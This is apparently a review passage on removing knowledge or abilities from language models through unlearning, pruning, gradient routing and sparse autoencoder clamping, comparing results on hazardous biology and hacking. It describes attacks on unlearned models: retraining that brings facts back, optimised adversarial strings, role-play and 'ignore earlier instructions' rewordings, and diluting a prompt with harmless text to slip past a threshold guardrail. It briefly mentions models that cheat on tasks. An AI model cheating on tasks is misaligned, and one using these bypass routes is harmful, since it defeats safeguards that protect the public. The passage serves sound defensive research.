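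The benefit of fact lookup was clearer when Guo and colleagues edited the models to associate a few athletes with a new sport instead of removing the original association. On multiple-choice questions, the models chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often after fact-lookup edits than after edits with the other main methods. The researchers then retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits. The researchers report in an appendix that the random and unrestricted versions were competitive with fact lookup on this test.

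These results agree with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing doesn't predict where editing works. They also suggest that a better understanding of how the model recalls facts can lead to edits that still work in new formats. But the method selects whole layers, so the results don't show that choosing individual neurons within those layers would help.

### Removing shared directions

Sondej and Yang select directions instead of neurons. Training on an example changes a weight matrix in proportion to the product of its input activations, a, and the gradient at its output, g. The change affects the matrix's output for another input with activations x in proportion to a · x, so it affects every input with similar activations.

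Suppose the activations are (10, 1, 0) for France's capital and (10, 0, 1) for Spain's. The first number might represent something general, such as a question about a capital. For the update on France, a · x is 101 for France and 100 for Spain, so the update damages both facts almost equally. If the experimenter removes the first direction from a before computing the update, the values become 1 and 0, and the update no longer affects Spain's capital. The effect on France is also much smaller, so training has to take larger steps or more of them.

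CIR finds such shared directions automatically. It collects activations and gradients from the texts to be forgotten, then removes their average and the directions in which they vary most. Sondej and Yang remove 24 such directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They assume that what many texts share is irrelevant to any single fact. AlphaEdit's projection instead protects the directions the model uses when processing a separate sample of ordinary text.

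Sondej and Yang had first tried masking. In an example with the two capitals, filtering out individual weights missed much of the damage, because the damage ran along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. Masking entire rows and columns reduced the ratio of damage to useful forgetting from 33% to 5%. This is close to selecting neurons, since a column of the output matrix is one neuron's output vector. Removing directions worked even better, which they attribute to single activations taking part in several representations.

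Researchers tested CIR on hazardous biology and hacking questions with Llama 3.1 8B. After unlearning, they retrained the model on related facts to see whether the removed ones came back. Measured after this retraining, accuracy had fallen 80 times as much with CIR as with the best rival method on biology questions, and 30 times as much on hacking questions. CIR also disrupted general performance only one-thirtieth as much.

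The "30 times less" figure mostly reflects when they stopped training. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let gradient difference and another rival method continue until it had risen by 3%. Under the stricter limit, the rivals lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so CIR does have an advantage, but the figure doesn't compare methods that forgot equally well. The ratios for accuracy are also very large because the rivals barely lowered it. And the model could have forgotten some harmless biology even though its average loss on Wikipedia rose by no more than 0.1%.

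Comparing runs with the same loss limit gives better evidence that the projection helps. With a limit of 0.5% and no retain training, accuracy on hacking questions after the attack was 57% without the projection and 44% with it. A new loss that acts directly on feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy further, to 37%. These results come from the best of the five layer ranges searched, but the projection helped in all five.

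Sondej and Yang also found that forgetting lasted better when it disrupted the model less. Across 50 runs, the attack reversed only the forgetting that took place after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. They chose the 0.1% limit by trial and error to fit these runs, so other models may need a different one.

### Random selections of the same size

Neither SIMU nor CLUE reports a comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, made this comparison for three other selection methods, including WAGLE. They let NPO change only the top 10% of output vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, then repeated the training on a random 10%. They compared forget quality when TOFU's model utility score had fallen to 95% of its original value. The random selections did better than all three methods in both models.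 None of the models came close to the retrained reference.

Those methods may have chosen the wrong neurons. To test this, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the authors it should remember, then taught it the authors it should later forget by changing only a random 10% of its output vectors. They therefore knew which vectors had learned the unwanted facts. Even so, unlearning through those vectors was no better than unlearning through a different random 10%. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures.

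They also trained each selection to reproduce the feed-forward outputs of the reference model. The wrong vectors could match these outputs about as well as the right ones. When a tenth of all output vectors can change, training can apparently cancel a fact's effect by changing other vectors. SIMU updates only 0.6% of rows, which would leave less room for this, although its attention layers can still change to compensate.

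In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They taught OLMo models the personal details of invented people, storing each of six groups in a different random 5% of the weights the experiment allowed to change. They then removed three of the groups. Existing methods barely targeted the right weights. When removing email addresses from the smaller model, the best scored 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gradient difference restricted to the correct weights removed the details about as well as the strongest rival, SimNPO, and did less harm to utility. Models treated this way also leaked the fewest email addresses after further training on other people's details, though SimNPO was equally resistant for phone and driver's licence numbers.

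This result conflicts with Lee and colleagues' findings less directly than it seems to. LACUNA compares updating the correct weights with other unlearning methods, not with applying gradient difference to a random set of weights of the same size. It also stores information about the forgotten and retained people in separate weights, which may make removal unusually easy. Lee and colleagues didn't retrain their models to see whether the facts came back. Updating the right weights could still help forgetting last, even if it makes no difference to the model's answers immediately afterwards.

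Selecting neurons at random clearly fails when a method can't retrain them. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) places adjustable gates on the neurons whose activations vary most on the forget set. When the experimenters instead gated the same number of random neurons in the same layers, all four models behaved almost as if nothing had been unlearned. A gate can only reduce what a neuron already contributes, whereas training can give an unrelated neuron a new output vector that counteracts the unwanted answer. Finding the right neurons therefore matters much more for methods that suppress neurons than for methods that retrain them.

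## Removing a whole ability by pruning neurons

Pruning deletes neurons, usually without further training. Researchers have used it to remove things much broader than a fact or a phone number, such as the ability to write code. In one way, a broad ability is easier to find than a single fact. Thousands of code samples have no wording in common, so neurons that stand out across all of them probably have something to do with code itself. But coding also draws on logic, arithmetic and English, which the model should keep.

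### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, compare each neuron's activity on a forget set, such as code, with its activity on a retain set, such as general text:

Score = I(forget set) / (I(retain set) + ε),

where I is the neuron's importance on a set of texts and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They tried four measures of importance. If z₁, …, z_N are the neuron's activations on N tokens and z̄ is their average, these are

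I_freq = (number of tokens with z > 0) / N

I_abs = (|z₁| + … + |z_N|) / N

I_rms = √((z₁² + … + z_N²) / N)

I_std = √(((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N).

They mostly used I_abs, the average size of the activation, because it was the most reliable. Each neuron's score is its average on code divided by its average on general text, the retain set. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores 6, while one that averages 3 and 2 scores 1.5. The first is pruned sooner, although the second is five times as active on code. Dividing by activity on the retain set should exclude most of the neurons that respond to almost any text, which the activation baseline in BERT failed to do. The score still ignores the neuron's output vector, so it can't distinguish a neuron that helps the model write code from one that is active on code but has little effect.

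Pochinkov and Schoots delete the top-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons, recalculate the scores on the smaller model and repeat, for up to 50 rounds. They recalculate because other neurons sometimes take over the function of deleted ones. In OPT-1.3B, deleting the same number in a single step worked slightly better when they deleted few neurons, but with larger deletions, accuracy on code sometimes rose as they deleted more.

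Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. Pruning that removed about 80% of OPT-6.7B's accuracy on code also removed about 20% of its accuracy on general text. When accuracy on general text had fallen by only 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. Perplexity followed a similar pattern, doubling on general text when it had risen 64-fold on code. The pruning was clearly selective, but a model whose perplexity on general text has doubled is badly damaged.

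Next-token accuracy is also an indirect measure of coding ability. Many tokens in code belong to brackets, line breaks and licence notices, and a model can fail to predict these without losing any understanding of algorithms. Pochinkov and Schoots partly addressed this by repeating the test without the 50 most common tokens, and found that pruning was slightly more selective. They leave open whether they removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code.

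They also compared feed-forward neurons with attention neurons, which are the individual numbers an attention head produces before its output matrix is applied. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the share of accuracy lost on code and the share lost on general text.

| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
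| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Pochinkov and Schoots conclude that feed-forward neurons are more specialised than attention neurons, but in Pythia the two types were practically equal. Pythia is the only one of the four models whose developers trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, though they had expected the opposite. The four models also differ in their training data and design, so comparing them can't show whether dropout is responsible.

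Pruning can also fail suddenly. In an experiment to make Llama 2 7B less toxic, deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons reduced the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. A second step of the same size reduced MMLU accuracy to 0% and raised perplexity above 100,000. Pruning only attention neurons didn't cause this collapse. The researchers suspect that the second step deleted a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations on which the whole model depends. Because a single step can do this much damage, someone using this method would need to test the model after every step.

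### Models that handle images and text

A model that accepts images can recognise a person from a photograph or a name. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) report in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* that unlearning methods designed for text often stop a model from giving information about a person when the question includes a photograph, but not when the question is text alone. Their method, MANU, prunes neurons in both the vision and language parts of the model.

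MANU also divides importance on the forget set by importance on the retain set, but it defines importance mainly by how differently a neuron responds to the two kinds of input. If A is the neuron's average absolute activation when there is an image and B is its average for text alone, the first measure is

|A − B| / (A + B + ε).

The second measure makes the same comparison using how often the neuron is active, and the third uses the squares of its activations. The fourth is the square root of the sum of the variances of its activations on the two kinds of input. MANU adds all four measures together.

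This is an odd way to find knowledge that both kinds of input can activate. The first measure is 0.6 for a neuron that averages 0.8 with an image and 0.2 without, but zero for one that averages 0.8 in both cases. Yet a neuron that responds equally to a person's face and name seems the best one to remove. Only the variance measure can reliably identify such a neuron. It is also the only one of the four that can exceed 1, so it may well determine many of the rankings.

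Liu and colleagues tested MANU on forgetting profiles of invented people rather than on removing a whole skill. These are multiple-choice scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B when the aim was to forget 10% of the profiles.

| Neurons pruned | Forgotten profiles | Retained profiles | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| 5% | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
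| 10% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

Pruning the first 2% of neurons produced most of the useful forgetting. Going from 2% to 10% lowered scores by another 3.6 points on the forgotten profiles but by 10.7 on the retained ones, leaving the model equally bad at both. In the second model, Idefics2-8B, the extra pruning also harmed retained profiles more than forgotten ones. At 2%, MANU compared well with gradient ascent and NPO, which generally lost more on the retained profiles. Liu and colleagues call the study preliminary and have not tested whether an attack can recover the forgotten profiles.

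### Neurons that hinder a task

The scores so far look for neurons that an ability uses. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* also looks for neurons that get in its way. The paper's method, NeuronLLM, turns a task into multiple-choice questions with four options and calculates

P = e^(score of the correct letter) / (sum of e^(score) over A, B, C and D).

It then uses integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on P. A neuron that makes all four letters more likely has no effect on P, but it could look helpful if the method used only the correct answer's probability over the whole vocabulary.

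A model may also answer correctly only because it tends to choose "B". NeuronLLM therefore presents each question in three versions, with the options in a different order, and adds up each neuron's scores across the three. If a neuron just makes the model more likely to choose "B", it helps when the correct answer is B and hurts in the other versions, so its scores tend to cancel. The search uses only five questions per task. It discards neurons that rank among the most helpful for one question and the most harmful for another, then keeps the 100 most helpful and the 100 most harmful of the rest.

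To degrade performance on a task, the experimenters zeroed helpful neurons and doubled the activations of harmful ones, changing 100 neurons in total. In Llama 2 7B, changing these neurons, about 0.03% of those in the feed-forward layers, reduced accuracy on four language tasks by 51% on average. The best alternative method, based only on helpful neurons, reduced it by 35%, and changing random neurons had almost no effect. Doubling the activations of helpful neurons and zeroing harmful ones raised accuracy by 17%.

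Changing only helpful neurons lowered accuracy by 42%, and changing only harmful ones lowered it by 45%, so both groups matter. The gain from combining them is less certain. The experimenters tried 11 mixes, from all helpful to all harmful, and reported the best one for each task. Because the mixes included each group alone, the best could hardly have done worse than either.

They also counted how many questions the model answered correctly in at least two of the three versions, and that number fell by 67%. Shuffling reduces the role of luck but doesn't eliminate it, since a model choosing at random would still pass about 16% of the time. A bigger concern for unlearning is that amplifying harmful neurons pushes the model towards wrong answers without deleting anything, so the change is easy to reverse.

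### Preparing for removal during training

All these methods must search a trained model for neurons whose roles nobody planned. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue that this search is very hard, and cite evidence that models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it quickly. They instead decide before training which neurons will learn the unwanted material, and delete them afterwards.

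Ordinary training works backwards from the loss L to find how each neuron's activation mᵢ should have been different. Gradient routing multiplies that signal by a mask value αᵢ, which depends on the text:

routed gradient = αᵢ × ∂L/∂mᵢ.

For unwanted text, αᵢ is 1 for the designated neurons and usually 0 for the others in the chosen layers. For all other text, training proceeds normally. Every neuron still contributes to the model's predictions, and the mask affects only which neurons learn.

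Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. They added neurons to some layers, routed selected tokens from the unwanted stories to these neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They then trained the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

Their larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69, but raised it more, by 1.94, on general web text. The removal looked selective only after they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and briefly tried to restore the biology using two examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology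 and 0.03 above it on web text. When they left the 20 routed tokens out of the loss measurement, the rise on biology was still 0.17, so the deleted neurons held knowledge beyond those words.

### The masking rule and the biology experiment

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) identifies a leak in the original method. Masking a neuron's activation gradient stops unwanted text from changing the neuron's input vector, but not its output vector, because the output vector's gradient doesn't pass through the activation. The paper's version, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It applies a different rule to each of three groups of text.

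| Text | Neurons that contribute to the prediction | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only the designated ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as safe | All except the designated ones | All except the designated ones |

The rule for safe text teaches the model to work without the designated neurons, so deleting them later does less damage.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. They labelled 10% of the other articles as safe and left the rest unlabelled.

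They compared this with data filtering, which leaves unwanted text out of training altogether. Their weak filter dropped articles classified as biology, and the strict filter also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and Earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each one into a penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model reaches that loss after 62% of the full computation.

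| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on other subjects because they used the same computation on fewer topics. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it lowered performance on general subjects by about 5% and hurt neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did.

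Shilov and colleagues argue that masking gives the best trade-off, because at any given loss on retained subjects it leaves the model worse at biology than either filter does. This comparison uses filtered models from earlier in training, before they had become as good at the retained subjects, so it shows that masking works better than stopping a filtered model early. A developer who can finish training still has to decide whether raising the biology penalty from 95% to 99% is worth the damage to medicine and chemistry. It probably isn't for a hobbyist's encyclopaedia model, but it might be for removing weapons knowledge, since the biology ability left by the 95% penalty corresponds to about five times as much of the original training as that left by the 99% penalty.

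The masked model was also slow to relearn biology. Fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text took 350 steps to bring it level with an ordinary model at biology, the same as with the strict filter, compared with 325 steps with the weak filter and 50 after RMU. When the models were matched by general ability, though, the masked model recovered faster than the weakly filtered one at first, so some of its biology knowledge was probably suppressed rather than removed.

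### Mislabelled text

Filtering pretraining data would be hard to beat if the labels were perfect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The resulting model's accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third, and it kept its useful abilities. But classifiers miss some relevant text and flag some irrelevant text. Shilov and colleagues cite one for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant text, although only 44% of what it flags is relevant. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

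Gradient routing tolerates missing labels better than filtering does because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled text first builds up useful knowledge in the designated neurons. These neurons are then also active on similar unlabelled text and help predict it. That leaves less error for the other neurons to correct, so they tend to learn less of the same material. In the stories experiment, routing beat filtering at removal whenever some labels were missing, though it harmed performance on the retained stories more. An alternative design let only one of two groups of neurons take part at a time, which prevents absorption. It worked only when every label was present.

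Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak into the rest of the model was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. The leak shrank as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

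The labels in these experiments were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss text that looks unusual, such as a dangerous method described in harmless-sounding terms. Such text may also fail to activate the designated neurons, in which case absorption would help least with the text that classifiers are more likely to miss.

### Larger models and several abilities

Both studies used models far smaller than current ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with several removable abilities and up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's neurons, and also updates the rest of the model with a probability that the developer sets. A higher probability makes the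 full model better at the subject but makes that knowledge harder to separate from the rest of the model.

GRAM was tested on an 800-million-parameter model trained on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing the group of neurons for one subject had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject. An unlearning method applied after training also seemed to work, but fine-tuning brought most of the knowledge back. Each of the four groups can be switched on or off, so one model has 16 possible versions. A developer might give a vetted laboratory the version with virology and everyone else the version without it. Filtering the training data requires a separate training run for each version, so GRAM needed a fifth of the computation for the five versions tested.

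Larger models without the virology neurons fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at virology in absolute terms than the smaller ones, which makes the wider gap less reassuring. An existing technique called LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a filtered model, did about as well as GRAM when all the labels were present, but GRAM did better when half the labels were missing or when several subjects were switched on together. All these results measure next-token prediction rather than performance on real tasks.

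Roland and colleagues did not resolve how to train such a model to follow instructions without spreading the sensitive knowledge again. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) offers one answer for mixture-of-experts models. During instruction training, the model continues to send hazardous material to the same few feed-forward networks, and the developer deletes those networks before release. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also applies routing after the original training, in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but to remove a habit of cheating on tasks rather than a body of knowledge.

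### Why related abilities suffer first

In the Wikipedia experiment, masking made the model 38% worse on the subjects closest to biology and only 5% worse on the rest. Part of this harm is unavoidable, because biology articles teach things that help to predict medical ones. The weak filter kept every article classified as medicine, chemistry or environment, and the model still did 7% worse on them. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing could reduce the harm.

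Absorption probably explains much of the remaining loss. Most medical articles had no label, so the biology neurons could learn from them. If those neurons were active on an article about infections, they would have stored some of what the model learned from it, and deleting them would have removed that knowledge. Absorption can therefore affect correctly labelled medical articles as well as mislabelled biology ones. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text update all the output vectors, the model kept more of the neighbouring subjects but also more biology. They report only one average for the three subjects.

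Selective pruning has a similar problem. A neuron that handles loops in every programming language will score close to 1 when Python is the forget set and code in general is the retain set. Few neurons then have high scores, and further pruning soon removes neurons that other languages also use. Pochinkov and Schoots did find it harder to separate Python from code than to separate code from general text, but their general code collection also contained Python, which made the test harder than necessary.

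NeuronLLM found some neurons that affected all four of its tasks, and others that helped one task and hindered another. When the experimenters excluded the shared neurons, degrading one task had much less effect on the others. Excluding them is a sensible precaution, but some may only help the model choose an answer letter, since every task had the same multiple-choice format.

Some abilities are also harder to separate than others. Filtering biology out of Wikipedia left a model about as good at biology as an ordinary model 5% of the way through training. In an experiment by Roland and colleagues with children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines was as good at predicting them as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, because other stories teach most of the same things. Anthropic warns that some abilities with both harmful and beneficial uses may be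 so closely tied to general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate them cleanly.

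## Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

Most of the methods so far alter neurons, and nearly all of them damage something close to the target, possibly because the neuron is the wrong unit to alter. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, point out that Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers of 9,216 neurons, about 240,000 in all, but learned from some 2 trillion tokens of text. Many neurons therefore have to be used for more than one fact.

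According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own mixture of neurons instead of its own neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B. Irish subjects raise both by 1, while poetry raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1. Ablating A halves the signal for both concepts. Subtracting the "both up" mixture removes the Irish signal and leaves poetry unchanged, but only because the two mixtures are at right angles. Three or more mixtures of two neurons can't all be at right angles to each other, so removing one concept will disturb others at least slightly.

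### Finding the mixtures

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that MicroEdit inserts into a model, tries to find these mixtures automatically. It takes a list of activations h from one place in the model, often the running state after some layer, and writes it as

h = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_Nv_N + ε.

Each v is a feature's fixed direction, and each f measures how active that feature is on the current token. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the size of ε and the number of features with a value above zero. The number of features, N, is typically in the tens of thousands, but only a few dozen are active on any one token.

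The sum looks much like the formula for a feed-forward layer, but the features belong to the autoencoder and not to the model itself.

### Clamping a feature

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether editing features could remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models. Whenever a chosen feature was active, they replaced its value f with a fixed negative number, −c. This moves the running state by −(c + f)v, where v is the feature's direction. If f is 3 and c is 20, the state moves 23 units against v, while setting the feature to zero would move it only 3.

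One sparse autoencoder feature responded to text about natural selection, mutation and fitness, and it was active on a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting it to zero had no effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall when the feature was set to about −10, and by −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong answer. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions didn't drop until the feature was set below −30.

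Clamping therefore doesn't really delete the fact. With the feature's own contribution removed, the model still had enough other information to answer, and its answer changed only when the clamp pushed the state well past zero. A model that had lost the fact would presumably spread its probability across the options, at least on average, instead of choosing a wrong one with near certainty. The effect also depended on the order of the options. The model got this question wrong in 19 of the 24 possible orderings, but for other questions and features the number ranged from 2 to 24.

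To remove more than one topic, Farrell and colleagues discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text, then chose those most often active on papers related to bioweapons. Clamping 10 to 20 of these features in Gemma 2 2B removed a significant share of the hazardous knowledge. For the same amount of forgetting, clamping caused a larger drop in performance on unrelated MMLU questions than RMU, the fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's internal state on hazardous text, but a smaller increase in loss on ordinary web text. Perhaps the chosen features respond to academic style as well as to biology, in which case exam questions would activate them more often than web pages do.

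RMU's low scores also call for caution, because part of the apparent forgetting in one of the models may be a breakdown in how it picks a letter. That model answered "A" to 62% of the questions after RMU, up from 25% before.

### Adding a condition

The obvious repair is to clamp less often. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the level of activity that triggers a clamp. They also chose features by comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology instead of with Wikipedia, which should spare features for biology in general. A second version, the refusal clamp, uses the hazardous features only as a trigger. When one of them is active, it clamps a different feature, one associated with refusing requests. These are the best results for each method in Gemma 2 2B:

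| Method | Hazardous biology | Four MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping with a higher trigger | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two columns by multiplying the share of above-guessing accuracy kept on MMLU by the share lost on hazardous biology. The refusal clamp scores 0.82, RMU 0.81 and the simpler clamp 0.80. Clamping thus roughly ties with RMU, a clear improvement on the first attempt at clamping. But the refusal clamp lost about 12% of the model's above-guessing accuracy on MMLU to gain four points of forgetting, while RMU lost none. The four MMLU subjects were history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so the test barely covers the harmless biology most at risk.

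The refusal clamp is also puzzling because it sets the refusal feature to −500, which should push the model away from refusing. When the researchers attacked the clamped model with an optimised string of extra text, it produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. The clamp probably works by disrupting the model whenever it detects the topic.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, make the condition depend on the whole prompt. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails or DSG, first scores each feature j by

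ratio = (average of fⱼ² on the forget set) / (average of fⱼ² on the retain set).

DSG scores features almost the same way selective pruning scores neurons, but it uses squared activations instead of absolute ones. Muhamed and colleagues justify the squares by showing that a feature's average squared activation is proportional to its Fisher information when the autoencoder's errors are small. Fisher information measures how sensitive the fit is to that feature's weights. DSG keeps the features with the highest ratios, then picks the most active of these on the forget set.

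DSG then computes ρ, the share of a prompt's tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active. If ρ is above a threshold, DSG clamps every chosen feature on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. In an experiment on hazardous biology, the threshold was the level that only 5% of Wikipedia passages exceed, and it separated WMDP questions from MMLU questions well. Muhamed and colleagues report that DSG balanced forgetting and utility much better than either static clamping or the leading fine-tuning methods. They also report that it used less computation and gave more stable results over a series of removals.

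They also offer a proof that a threshold on ρ is the best possible test for a given rate of false alarms. The stated condition, that ρ tends to be higher on the forget set, isn't quite enough. Each increase in ρ would also have to make the prompt more likely to belong to the forget set.

Because ρ is calculated over the whole prompt, DSG can misjudge prompts that mix hazardous and harmless text. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a hazardous question has 30 tokens, 6 of which activate a chosen feature. Then ρ is 0.2, and DSG applies its clamp. If the user adds 60 tokens of harmless text, ρ falls to 0.07 and the model answers normally. A long hazardous passage followed by a harmless question would trigger the clamp for both. BLUR uses this kind of mixed prompt to test unlearned models.

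Like APNEAP, all these versions leave the weights unchanged, so they suit only models that people reach through a company's servers, as both Farrell and colleagues and Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either. Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

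### Using features to guide a weight change

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, use the autoencoder to plan a permanent change, after which the model runs without it. Their method, SSPU, ranks features much as DSG does. The directions of the top features span a "relevant" subspace, and those of the features least active on the forget set span an "irrelevant" one. SSPU then minimises

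L = ‖h_forget − c‖² + α‖h_retain − h_original‖² + λ‖δ_outside‖².

The first term pushes the model's state on hazardous text towards c, a random vector within the irrelevant subspace. The second keeps its state on retained text close to what it was. The third penalizes δ_outside, the part of the weight change that lies outside the relevant subspace, so SSPU discourages such changes but doesn't forbid them. Without the third term, and if c could point in any direction, this would essentially be RMU.

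What SSPU trains is one of the two sets of input vectors of the neurons in three early layers. It therefore ends up altering neurons after all, and the features only shape the direction of the change. Wang and colleagues removed hacking knowledge from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B:

| Method | Hacking | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
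| Gradient ascent | 29.1% | 50.9% | 46.4% | 0.8% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 52.4% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| Steering with one feature, strength −200 | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

SSPU lowered the score on hacking questions the most, and it preserved slightly more of the model's arithmetic ability than RMU did. Its lead on hacking means less than it seems to, because RMU had already removed most of what the model knew about hacking. Guessing gives 25%, and a score just below that isn't evidence of deeper forgetting than one just above it. The comparison also used only one random seed per method.

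The GSM8K scores are more useful because they reveal a loss that MMLU alone would have missed. After gradient ascent and NPO, the models still scored above 50% on MMLU, which might pass for moderate damage, but they could no longer do grade-school arithmetic.

The comparison is harsh on feature steering, which does very badly here, because it uses a strength of −200. That would be expected to damage the model. Farrell and colleagues needed only about −20 to change an answer with one feature, though in another model, and found that the loss on ordinary text rose steeply at larger values. The table also doesn't include a version of steering with a condition like DSG's.

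Wang and colleagues then rewrote the hacking questions as hypothetical scenarios, role-play, short stories and orders to ignore earlier instructions. The steered model scored between 33% and 42% on these, so rewording recovered much of the knowledge. The SSPU model scored 25% or less.

It is unclear how much of SSPU's success comes from the features. It uses 1,024 of them, while this model's running state has 2,304 dimensions, so the subspaces are not narrow. The paper describes the irrelevant subspace as at right angles to every relevant direction, but SSPU builds the two subspaces separately, which doesn't ensure this. A version with two random subspaces of the same size would have shown whether the autoencoder contributes anything.

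### Erasing private data with features and with neurons

Chen and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features most directly. They generated 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, worded each one six ways, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B on them. They then erased facts using two methods. The neuron method located neurons with an attribution technique and set their output vectors to zero, as Dai and colleagues did in BERT.

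The paper's own method, FeatureErase, starts from the features that are active on a fact. It switches on one feature at a time in the autoencoder's decoder to get that feature's pattern over the layer's neurons. Wherever the pattern exceeds 0.1, it sets the corresponding weights to zero.

| Measure | 2B, features | 2B, neurons | 9B, features | 9B, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erased, original wording | 81% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
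| Fact erased, other wordings | 77% | 25% | 67% | 20% |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 60% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

FeatureErase scored best on every measure, by a very large margin on other wordings of a fact. Neuron editing had the same weakness with other wordings in Llama 3, where zeroing the neurons for one wording often left the model able to recall the fact from others. Features seem to capture a fact across its wordings much better than neurons do, which is what an operator removing private data needs most.

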